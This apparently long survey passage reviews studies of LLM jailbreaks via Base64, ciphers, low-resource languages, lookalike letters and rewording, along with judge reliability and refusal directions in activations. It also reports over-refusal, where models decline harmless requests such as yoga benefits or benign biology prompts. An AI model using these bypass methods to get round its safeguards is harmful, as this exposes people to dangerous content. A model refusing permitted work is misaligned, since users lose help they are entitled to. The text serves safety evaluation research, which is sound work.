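GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to all 32 requests when it received only Base64. It refused 53% of them when an instruction introduced the encoded text. The model had shown no sign that it could read Base64, so those refusals probably had little to do with the content of the requests.

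*Jailbroken* attributes the results to mismatched generalisation, because a large model can learn to follow Base64 instructions during pretraining without seeing an example of refusing one. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow such instructions and GPT-4 could, so the weakness appeared as models became more capable. The researchers expected this to happen again with other formats. GPT-4's replies to ROT13 were unclear 62% of the time, and the researchers suggested that a successor might read ROT13 reliably.

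They had no access to the companies' training data, so this account is an inference from how the models behaved.

They also sent each model one harmless question in every format. GPT-4 answered it in all the Base64 versions. Claude failed to answer it in the version that asked for a Base64 reply, although it complied with 12 harmful requests in that version. One question is therefore too few to measure how often a model understands a format or refuses harmless requests in it.

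### Ciphers with instructions attached

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested more encodings on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They used 199 prompts in each of 11 subject areas, in English and Chinese. Their method, CipherChat, puts each encoded request in a long prompt that tells the model to act as a cipher expert, explains the cipher and includes three encoded examples of harmful answers. A program decodes the replies, and GPT-4 labels them safe or unsafe.

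To check whether the models could use each cipher, the researchers first read 50 replies per cipher. They counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant to the request, so a clear refusal could be valid. The table gives the percentages of valid and unsafe replies to English prompts about crime. The ASCII cipher replaces each letter with its standard computer code.

| Form of the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo, valid | GPT-3.5 Turbo, unsafe | GPT-4, valid | GPT-4, unsafe |
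|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Plain, with harmful examples | 100 | 3.5 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Atbash | 0 | not reported | 24 | not reported |
| Morse code | 0 | not reported | 86 | 55.3 |
| Caesar | 0 | not reported | 94 | 73.4 |
| ASCII | 48 | 37.2 | 100 | 68.3 |
| Cipher-expert prompt and examples, but no cipher | 100 | 38.2 | 96 | 70.9 |

GPT-4 gave more unsafe replies than GPT-3.5 Turbo, hence the paper's title. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's lower rate for ASCII seems to be because it had trouble reading the text. If only valid replies can be unsafe, about 78% of its valid replies were unsafe (37.2 out of 48), compared with 68% of GPT-4's. This estimate is rough because the validity figures come from samples of 50, but it isn't evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo was better at refusing requests it could read.

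In the last row, the prompt referred to a cipher, but the request, the examples and the reply were all in ordinary English. GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies 70.9% of the time, about as often as with a real cipher. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a "secret cipher" of its own. A simpler explanation is that the surrounding prompt overcame the refusals, and that enciphering the text added little. The harmful examples alone produced only 1.0% unsafe replies.

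The study therefore shows that GPT-4 could read several ciphers and give harmful answers in them, but not how many refusals would have failed if encoding the requests had been the only change.

The Chinese results also suggest that a model that reads encoded requests better doesn't necessarily give more unsafe replies. GPT-4 gave valid replies to 98% of requests written in Unicode, a numerical code for characters, and 10.7% of its replies were unsafe. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 72% and 26.6%.

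### When a developer closes one encoding

Yong and colleagues included Base64 as a comparison in their translation study. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered one of their 520 harmful requests in Base64, or 0.19%, even though they too asked for the reply in Base64. The version in *Jailbroken* had answered 11 of 32 a few months earlier. The two studies used different requests, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against this particular attack.

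The same version of GPT-4 still answered 53% of the requests in Zulu, and it gave unsafe replies in Morse code and the Caesar cipher when given CipherChat's prompts. A developer could block harmful requests in Base64 by adding Base64 examples to the refusal training or by running a filter that decodes it, but these steps might not affect Morse code or Zulu. A low rate of unsafe answers for one well-known encoding is therefore poor evidence that refusals generalise to unfamiliar formats.

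It's also unclear why GPT-4 refused. The labelling rules counted replies saying it didn't understand the language as refusals, on the grounds that this works as a safety mechanism. GPT-4 had read Base64 well that spring, so it's unlikely that it couldn't read the requests. But Yong and colleagues sent no harmless requests in Base64, so their 99.6% refusal rate could also mean that GPT-4 had started refusing everything in that format.

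*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) handles unreadable text more carefully. The researchers report no ROT13 results because none of their models could decode it, and they left Llama 3.1 8B out of the Base64 test because it couldn't decode Base64. Counting those models as safe would have made the risk look lower. The other two models were each tested on 150 Base64 requests, and 20.9% of replies from Qwen2.5 14B and 17.8% from Qwen2.5 32B scored above a low threshold for harmful content. Some open models were therefore still giving harmful answers to Base64 requests long after GPT-4 had stopped.

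SORRY-Bench's results, by contrast, include models that couldn't read the encodings, which is why encoding seemed to make most of the models safer.

### Adding the harmless requests

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how models respond to harmful and harmless requests, which the earlier studies had not done. They gave each of four open-weight models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

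The researchers sent every request in plain English and again with 21 Latin letters replaced by Cyrillic lookalikes. They put a short template before the encoded text to indicate that the request was encoded. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused and the harm gap in percentage points.

| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Harm gap | Lookalike, harmful | Lookalike, harmless | Harm gap |
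|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

Llama refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless requests, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. An ordinary safety test would miss this because it reports only the harmful requests. All four models refused between 91% and 99% of those, so they would all look robust, and Llama would look the best. Qwen tied with Mistral for the lowest refusal rate on harmful requests, but its rate on harmless requests was 61 points lower.

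Lookalike letters raised Mistral's refusals of harmful requests from 38% to 91%, and its refusals of harmless requests even more, from 1% to 63%. A test with only harmful requests would therefore have made the letters seem to make Mistral much safer. Its harm gap fell by nine points, which could be due to chance, but the falls in the other three models are too large for that.

Lookalike letters also removed most of the differences in how often the models refused harmful requests. Their refusal rates spanned 57 points in plain English and only 8 with lookalike letters. Four identical models would typically differ by about 4 points in a test of this size, so the remaining differences are of little use for ranking the models. On harmless requests, the range of refusal rates grew from 15 points to 69.

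In a separate test, the four models decoded and restated 88% to 98% of the harmful requests, so failure to read the text doesn't explain these results. They did about equally well with harmless requests, except for Tülu, which restated 78% of the harmless ones and 88% of the harmful ones.

The refusal counts here can include replies that didn't decline the request, because the researchers told the judge, GPT-5 mini, to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant to it. When they gave the judge only the encoded text as a reply, it labelled all 1,500 items as refusals. They therefore recalculated each harm gap without the replies that repeated the request, and the gaps for lookalike letters barely changed.

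That check doesn't remove the irrelevant replies. Two other AI models relabelled a sample of 200 responses and attributed an estimated 63% and 49% of the responses the judge had labelled refusals to repetition or irrelevance. Llama clearly stopped treating harmful and harmless requests differently. It is less certain whether it declined nearly all of them, as the paper's title implies, or often failed to engage with them.

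### What the template does

The encoded requests had both lookalike letters and a template announcing an encoding, while the plain requests had neither. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues added a condition with plain English in the same template. They repeated the other conditions at the same time, so some figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Harmless refused, plain (%) | Template only (%) | Encoded (%) | Harm gap, plain | Template only | Encoded |
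|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 83 | 99 | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11 | 12 | 33 | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16 | 46 | 50 | 80 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 12 | 64 | 36 | 48 | 27 |

Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests when they were in readable English but the template labelled them as encoded. The template accounts for 67 of the 84 points that Llama's harm gap lost, and for 28 of the 37 that Tülu's lost. In Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the lookalike letters caused nearly all of the loss. Mistral's harm gap grew with the template alone, then shrank when lookalikes replaced the letters.

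Without this control, all of these losses would have looked like effects of the encoding. CipherChat's no-cipher condition points to the same problem, although its prompt made GPT-4 more likely to comply, while this template makes Llama more likely to refuse.

The control may itself confuse the model, which is falsely told that plain text is encoded. The study also has no condition that uses lookalike letters without the template, so it can't show whether the letters alone would have had the same effect.

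### A second set of characters

Zhang and colleagues tried seven encodings, but only two passed their checks for readability and for repeated text on more than one model. The second was Unicode's mathematical bold letters, which look like ordinary bold type but have different codes from normal letters.

| Model | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 41 | 18 |
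| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 77 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 44 | 6 | 38 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 100 | none (unreadable) |

Llama's gap fell to zero with lookalike letters but not with this encoding, so the complete loss depends on the combination of model and encoding. Qwen's gap was almost as large here as in plain English.

The bold letters also reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 92% to 59% in Llama and from 95% to 44% in Tülu. With lookalike letters, both rates stayed above 90%. People can easily read both encodings, but their effects on the models were very different, so the results for one would be a poor guide to the other.

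Some of these lost refusals may be real violations, but the study can't show how many because it reports no rates of harmful compliance. The researchers dropped those figures after finding that their judge for harmful answers flagged 61% to 70% of replies to plain, harmless requests.

Mistral couldn't decode the bold letters at all, so its refusal rate on the harmful requests was 100%, which would be a perfect result on an ordinary safety test. None of the four models could read Base64, and all four had refusal rates near 100% on text they couldn't read, whether the request was harmful or harmless.

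### Three stages of safety training

Differences between four models could come from their size, training data or training methods. Tülu 3 allows a more controlled comparison because its developers released the version produced by each of three successive training stages: supervised fine-tuning, training directly on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

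| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful refused (%) | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Plain, harmless refused (%) | 45 | 17 | 16 |
| Plain harm gap | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Lookalike, harmful refused (%) | 99 | 90 | 94 |
| Lookalike, harmless refused (%) | 79 | 61 | 48 |
| Lookalike harm gap | 20 | 29 | 46 |

The later stages made the model much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in both formats, entirely because it refused fewer harmless requests. A test with only harmful requests in lookalike letters would not have shown this improvement, since the refusal rate for those requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance. The harm gap rose by 26 points over the same period (95% confidence interval 14 to 38).

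Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training didn't repair the damage from encoding, because the lookalike gap was 35 points below the plain gap after the first stage and still 34 points below it after the third. That conclusion depends on subtracting the gaps. As a share of the plain gap, the lookalike gap grew from just over a third to well over half, which looks more like a partial repair. By either measure, the final model was still much worse at separating the two kinds of request when they contained lookalike letters.

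### Evidence from larger models

The harm-gap results come from small open models, one set of 200 requests and mostly one encoding. The researchers also chose their encodings and thresholds using those 200 requests and didn't test any of the results on new data. Larger models read encoded text better and may separate harmful from harmless requests better too.

Zhang and colleagues checked 11 earlier papers on attacks that transform a prompt. Only one, by Handa and colleagues (2025), measured how often models rejected harmless requests in encoded form. In the worst case, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless requests as unsafe. That study had no matching plain-English figures for comparison.

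Recent commercial models rarely complied with encoded requests in Latif and colleagues' SORRY-Bench tests. The benchmark has no matched harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the models recognised the harm, failed to read the text or rejected the format.

Other evidence suggests that a high refusal rate needs the same scrutiny in commercial models. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biology research prompts in plain text, with no encoding. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of them, but it also refused in 91.7% of its replies to the benign group (12 prompts, each sent five times), so the high rate may not reflect caution about dangerous research specifically. Framing greatly changed some models' refusal rates. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of prompts in the standard version and 86.7% under one of four other framings.

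### Whether a model should refuse to decode

Decoding a harmful request is a different task from answering it. A moderator who finds a coded message on a forum might ask a model what it says. If the message turns out to be a harmful request, the moderator learns what somebody asked for but not how to do it. A model that refuses a harmful request in English but decodes its encoded form without answering it has therefore not broken the refusal relation.

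Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) argue in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* that models should usually decode harmful instructions but withhold text that is itself harmful advice. They encoded harmless texts, harmful instructions and the openings of harmful answers in nine ciphers, then asked five models from 2024 to decode them. The models could understand only a few of the simplest ciphers.

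Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drop in accuracy on harmful text. Across four simple ciphers, it exactly decoded 71% of the harmless texts, 46% of the harmful instructions and 51% of the harmful answers. Excluding one cipher that every model found almost unreadable, it decoded about 95% of the harmless texts and 61% of the harmful instructions. GPT-4o seems to have withheld much less. Across all four ciphers, it decoded 48% of the harmless texts, 42% of the harmful instructions and 47% of the harmful answers.

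The researchers read these drops as refusals, but they measured decoding accuracy and didn't label the replies. Their figures suggest that the drops have more than one cause. On the Caesar cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% to 64%, and a score for overlapping words and phrases fell by about as much, from 1.00 to 0.65. That fits Claude decoding about two thirds of the instructions perfectly and refusing the rest. On Atbash, exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but the overlap score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89. Claude must have decoded most of the instructions it no longer matched exactly with only small slips or changed words, rather than refusing them.

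The harmless texts also covered different subjects and styles from the harmful ones, so some of the difference may come from the texts themselves.

Maskey and colleagues then added safety filters to GPT-4o. One rejects text that looks statistically unusual. Another, Meta's Llama Guard model, labels text as safe or unsafe and can check either the user's message or the reply. The table shows the percentage of Caesar cipher texts that GPT-4o decoded exactly with each filter in place.

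| Filter | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 76 | 95 |
| Unusual-text filter on the message | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama Guard on the message | 88 | 73 | 93 |
| Llama Guard on the reply | 91 | 7 | 23 |

The unusual-text filter blocked nearly all Caesar cipher text, harmful or not, but let Morse code through. Llama Guard made almost no difference when it checked the user's message, presumably because it couldn't read the cipher. When it checked GPT-4o's reply, in which the text was already decoded, it blocked most of the harmful material without affecting the harmless texts.

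It also blocked most of the harmful instructions, including those a moderator might have good reason to read. *Jailbroken* points out that a filter that checks replies would miss a harmful one written in Base64 if it couldn't decode Base64.

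## Separating real violations from false ones

In most large paired tests, software labels the responses and flags each pair where a refusal seems to have turned into harmful compliance. Many flagged pairs are not violations. The transformation may have changed the request's meaning, the answer may be useless, the label may be wrong, or the model may have answered differently by chance.

### Four checks on a flagged pair

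Suppose a library's chatbot must not reveal how a mystery novel ends. A reader asks "Who is the murderer?" and the chatbot refuses. A tester then changes the question, and the software flags the new response as compliance. The table shows how that flag could be false.

| Check | How the flagged pair could fail it |
|---|---|
| The altered prompt asks for the same thing | It now reads "Who is the detective?", which the chatbot is free to answer |
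| The response contains the forbidden content | The chatbot says that the murderer is whoever committed the crime |
| The label is right | The chatbot says "I'd rather not spoil it", but the software looks only for "sorry" and "cannot" |
| The change recurs | The chatbot names the murderer once in ten tries, and does the same with the original question |

For the last check, the tester has to repeat the original prompt as well as the altered one, as Zhou and colleagues did, because some models answer many unaltered requests if asked often enough. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Llama 2 7B complied with none of 50 harmful requests when it had one try at each. With 100 tries at each, a model judge found harmful compliance on 50% of them, and one of the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading. If the requests had also been reworded, a tester might have attributed the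 compliance to the rewording.

### From 312 flagged pairs to 19 violations

Moshood and colleagues applied most of these checks to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Their method, LEST (LLM Evaluation through Specification-driven Testing), starts with the safety claims in the two models' system cards. Software extracted 178 statements from the cards. Three researchers picked out 56 safety claims and set aside 27 that no prompt could test, mostly because they described internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders can't repeat.

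They then chose 97 source prompts from SORRY-Bench: 62 about violence and other harmful content, 22 about fairness and bias, and 13 about mental health and self-harm. Claude refused 94 of them and GPT-5.5 refused 93.

A program repeatedly picked a random prompt from a pool and altered it with one of seven operators, also chosen at random. If the result passed automatic checks of grammar, naturalness, similarity of meaning and difference in wording, the program returned it to the pool, so a prompt could change several times. After five 20-minute runs and a stricter selection, the researchers had 1,836 altered prompts from 87 of the 97 sources.

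The table gives a harmless example of each operator and adds up the results for both models. An eligible pair is an altered prompt sent to a model that had refused the source prompt.

| Operator | Example | Eligible pairs | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "How do I mend a tap?" → "What is the way to repair a tap?" | 1,143 | 95 | 8 |
| Word substitution | "the best café" → "the nicest café" | 965 | 50 | 4 |
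| Identity change | "a song about Canadians" → "a song about Belgians" | 591 | 100 | 3 |
| Added adjective or adverb | "how to leave a party" → "how to quietly leave a party" | 446 | 32 | 3 |
| Deleted adjective or adverb | "how to quickly mend a tap" → "how to mend a tap" | 226 | 33 | 1 |
| First person to third, or the reverse (two operators) | "where I can buy a lamp" → "where a person can buy a lamp" | 46 | 2 | 0 |
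| Total | | 3,417 | 312 | 19 |

Each prompt is listed under the last operator applied to it, so an earlier change may have caused the result. With only 19 confirmed cases, the table can't show which operator is most effective.

Three automatic classifiers voted on whether each response refused or complied. Their votes produced the 312 flags, 126 for Claude and 186 for GPT-5.5. Three researchers then reviewed every flagged pair.

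The reviewers rejected 159 pairs because the altered prompt no longer had the harmful intent of its source, and couldn't agree about the intent of another 18. Of the remaining 135 pairs, the intent was preserved in 88 and unclear in 47. The model hadn't really complied in 94 of the 135. The reviewers confirmed 19 as real violations and left 22 undecided.

The reviewers rejected 253 of the 312 flagged pairs, confirmed 19 as real violations and reached no verdict on 40. The often-quoted 6.1% is the share of flags they confirmed, so it is a lower bound on the share that were correct. If all the undecided pairs were real violations, that share would be 19%. The reviewers' agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.56).

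The altered prompts were better overall than these rejections suggest. In a separate sample of 150, 89% kept the harmful intent, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. A model should answer a prompt that has lost its harmful part, so faulty prompts are much more likely to be flagged. Even if most prompts in a random sample are sound, most of those that seem to have broken a refusal may not be.

Moshood and colleagues also sent each flagged prompt four more times, and the classifiers labelled about 80% of the new responses as compliance. That figure covers all 312 prompts, including many that had become harmless, which a model should answer every time. The last of the four checks is incomplete because the researchers don't give a separate figure for the 19 confirmed cases and report no repeat runs of the source prompts.

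### Choosing the denominator

The same 19 cases give several rates, which answer different questions.

| Measure | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases among flagged pairs | 19 of 312 (6.1%) | How far to trust the automatic flags |
| Confirmed cases among eligible pairs | 19 of 3,417 (0.56%) | How often one altered prompt broke a refusal |
| Refusals broken at least once | 11 of 167 (6.6%) | How many refusals failed after about 20 alterations each |
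| Claims contradicted | 6 of 9 (67%) | How many of the claims that could be checked had a counterexample |

The 0.56% rate is comparable with results from studies that try one altered prompt per request. The 6.6% is a union across altered prompts, so it is comparable with results from studies that try many per request. The 6.1% is not a failure rate.

Six of nine claims were contradicted, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because one violation can count against several claims. Claude had only one confirmed violation on mental health and self-harm, and that response accounts for four of the six contradicted claims. Its six confirmed violations on violence contradicted none of its claims. The researchers also agreed only moderately about which claims a broken refusal would contradict (kappa 0.46). A single response can disprove a claim that a model always refuses something,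 but not a claim about how often it refuses.

Some operators also change more than the wording. In the paper's main example, Claude refused a request for slurs that the user could use against one racial group. The altered version asks what slurs will be used against a different group. Claude listed some, both in the original run and in four more.

This is a real inconsistency in how Claude applies its policy, since insulting one group is no more acceptable than insulting another. But the two prompts ask for different things, and the altered one also drops the user's plan to use the slurs. The test checks the same safety property in both prompts, whereas the refusal relation requires both to make the same request. Changes of speaker raise a similar problem, because someone seeking help for themselves may need a different answer from someone asking about a third party. Without the three cases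 that ended with an identity change, at most 16 confirmed violations meet the stricter standard.

The reviewers read only flagged pairs, so the study measures false alarms but not missed violations, a limitation that Moshood and colleagues acknowledge. The classifiers left 3,105 eligible pairs unflagged. If 1% of those were real violations, the study missed 31, more than the 19 it found. If the researchers had read a random sample of 300 unflagged pairs and found no violations, they could have ruled out a rate that high with about 95% confidence. Without such a sample, 19 is only a minimum.

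### Answers with nothing usable in them

Souly, Lu and colleagues (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak that Yong and colleagues had reported in Scots Gaelic. Yong and colleagues had published only the beginning of GPT-4's answer to a request about a weapon. Souly and colleagues sent the same request to the same version of GPT-4 three times and read the full answers. The openings were similar to the published one, but the answers only told the reader to plan, gather materials, build and test, with no detail that would help anyone do it.

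They built a judge, StrongREJECT, that measures whether an answer is useful to the person who asked. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The ratings are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A vague answer that sounds fairly convincing might be rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. These become 0.25 and 0.75, for a score of 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does an incoherent answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

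To compare this judge with others, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses from four models to requests altered by 17 jailbreak methods. The table shows how far each judge's average score was from the human average on a scale of 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

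| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 asked to rate harm | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained version | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Phrase matching overstated jailbreak success by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order, because those that most often avoided a refusal phrase tended to produce worse answers.

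Souly and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o, so refusals couldn't affect either result. The jailbreaks that were best at avoiding refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of the answers in both tests. A transformation can therefore avoid a refusal but also make the answer worse, which the researchers noticed especially with unusual encodings.

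StrongREJECT rates answers on how specific and convincing they are, not on whether they are correct, so a fluent set of false instructions could score highly.

The measured success rate of a translation attack can depend heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* translated 50 requests into the four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues used, and counted the best of the four responses from each of three small open models. The success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Translation was the most successful of eight attacks by the first two measures and the least successful by the third.

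The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor answers it. The 2.7% is not a corrected figure for GPT-4, which was much better at these languages than the three small models. Also, nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting.

### How far judges disagree

Refusals are much easier to label than harmful compliance. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, labeled responses from 21 open models on four benchmarks. The over-refusal rates based on the two judges' labels had a correlation of 0.990, but the harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. For Llama 3.1 8B on one benchmark, the judges put over-refusal at 8.61% and 8.71%, but their figures for harmful compliance differed tenfold,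 at 0.11% and 1.12%.

The judges disagreed mostly about responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a warning followed by an answer. Part of the low correlation may be due to many of the models having harmful-compliance rates close to zero, since small errors can change the models' order when their true rates differ so little.

The correlation also doesn't show which judge was better. One of the researchers read 50 cases that the paper describes as disagreements, and reports agreeing with Llama in 47 and with Qwen in 41. These counts can't both be right, because a person can agree with only one of two judges who disagree.

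Searching through many responses makes judge errors worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses that the small version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. The responses came from direct requests and automated attacks on four open models, including one attack that tried up to 10,000 times per request. Probably only about 22% of the flags were correct. The paper counts 1,437 of the responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but it swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. It also says that responses became rarer with each step up its five-point scale of harm, which is only possible if the counts are right.

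The same judge had almost no average error in the test by Souly and colleagues. But an attack that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the judge flags will collect the judge's mistakes, even if they are rare. The labellers also used a different definition of harm, which counted an attempt to comply even if the information was wrong.

The researchers then tested four other judges on these responses, and on average they did little better than chance. That result probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because one judge had already flagged every response in the test as harmful. Since the researchers labelled only flagged responses, they also couldn't measure missed violations.

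Two studies that checked both flagged and unflagged responses found errors in opposite directions.

| Study | Responses checked | False alarms | Missed harmful responses | Effect on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* (2025), on models that take audio input | 500 | 43 | 3 | 8 points too high |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 10 | 26 | 6 points too low |

Automatic judges also miss some harmful responses, which can create false violations. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, 259 English prompts got responses that the judge labelled safe, and 35 of those prompts (13.5%) got unsafe responses in Hausa, a West African language. But if the 270 checked responses were typical of the study, about a quarter of the judge's "safe" labels were wrong. Some of the 35 prompts had therefore probably got unsafe responses in English too, in which case translation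 changed nothing. Reviewers need to check the labels on both the source and transformed responses.

### What this means for older results

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common real violations are, so it would be a mistake to multiply older success rates by 6.1%.

A judge that is fairly good for measuring common failures can be nearly useless for measuring rare ones. Suppose a judge catches every real violation but also flags 9% of the other pairs, close to the rate at which the classifiers in LEST raised flags that the reviewers didn't confirm. If half of the pairs are real violations, the judge flags 54.5% of all pairs, and only 8% of those flags are false. If 0.5% of pairs are real violations, it flags about 9.5% of all pairs, and 95% of those flags are false.

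Rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense got past the refusals of GPT-4o and other 2024 models so often that false alarms of this kind couldn't explain most of the effect, although the exact figures depend on the judge. Small differences are the most easily explained by judge error. If a paper reports that a transformation raised harmful compliance from 1% to 4%, based on one unchecked judge, the whole increase could be error.

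Human labelling helped some of the older studies avoid counting false violations as real ones. Yong and colleagues labelled unclear replies separately and found success rates of 29% for Hmong and 53% for Zulu. If they had counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, those rates would have been 95% and 83%. The Base64 results in *Jailbroken* were also labelled by people, though they cover only 32 requests.

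These labels don't show whether the answers were useful. The vague Scots Gaelic answers that Souly and colleagues obtained were on topic, so they would have counted as compliance under Yong and colleagues' rules. The share of Zulu replies that would have helped someone cause harm could therefore be well below 53%.

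## Why refusals fail to carry over

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Khmer. It may have failed to detect the harm in the Khmer version, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. A paired test can't distinguish these cases because the response looks the same in both, so researchers examine the numbers the model computes as it processes the request.

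### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Gaps in training coverage | Refusals fail mostly in forms that are rare in the refusal training data. Adding examples of a form fixes the problem, even for new requests. |
| Weak recognition of harm | After the transformation, the model's internal numbers are much the same for harmful and harmless requests. |
| Recognition without refusal | The internal numbers still differ between harmful and harmless requests, but the model answers both. |
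| Reliance on surface cues | Removing certain words or phrasings stops refusals, and adding them to harmless requests causes refusals. |

These explanations can overlap, because a gap in training coverage could lead to any of the other three, which concern the trained model rather than the data. The term "mismatched generalisation", from *Jailbroken*, doesn't distinguish between the explanations because it doesn't specify which step fails.

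Behavioural tests partly support two of the explanations. After training on past-tense refusals, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused new past-tense requests, as the coverage explanation predicts. Llama 3.1 8B refused most harmless requests in plain English when a template labelled them as encoded, so a surface cue can cause refusals. But neither result shows whether a model that answers a harmful request has detected the harm.

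### A linear signal for harm

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Let h(x) be the list for the last token of prompt x at one chosen layer. To look for a signal of harm, researchers average h(x) over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result, v, is a direction pointing from the harmless average towards the harmful one. Researchers often rescale v to length 1.

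The score of a new prompt is

s(x) = h(x)·v

which means multiplying each number in h(x) by the matching number in v and adding up the results. A higher score puts the prompt further towards the harmful side.

In an invented example with two activations, the harmful prompts average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4. A new prompt with activations (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0, which is closer to the harmful average.

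A score like this shows only a correlation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested whether the direction v affects what a model does. They computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the part of the activations along v, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added v, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

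However, the vector v can represent more than harmfulness. The models refused most of the harmful prompts and answered most of the harmless ones, so v also reflects whether the model is about to refuse. Some researchers call it a refusal direction and others a harmfulness direction, although they calculate it the same way. The vector also includes any other average difference between the two sets of prompts, such as subject or style. The harmless prompts in these studies come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and do not match the harmful ones in subject.

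### More than one direction

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds involved safety, such as refusals to write hate speech or help with crime. Others had different causes, such as a question with missing information or a task the model couldn't do.

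In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Removing a safety direction eliminated most refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Refusal therefore involves several directions that partly overlap.

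Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The test prompts were chosen so that each model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones before any direction was added. At the strength reported for Gemma, every direction raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals, which ranged from moral objections to brief statements of confusion.

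If adding v makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may just be refusing more of everything. Experiments that restore refusals this way are therefore informative about harm only if the researchers also report how many harmless requests the model refuses. Joad and colleagues also cite Zhang and Sun (2026), who separate a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out a refusal, which a single score would mix together.

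### Harm scores in 23 languages

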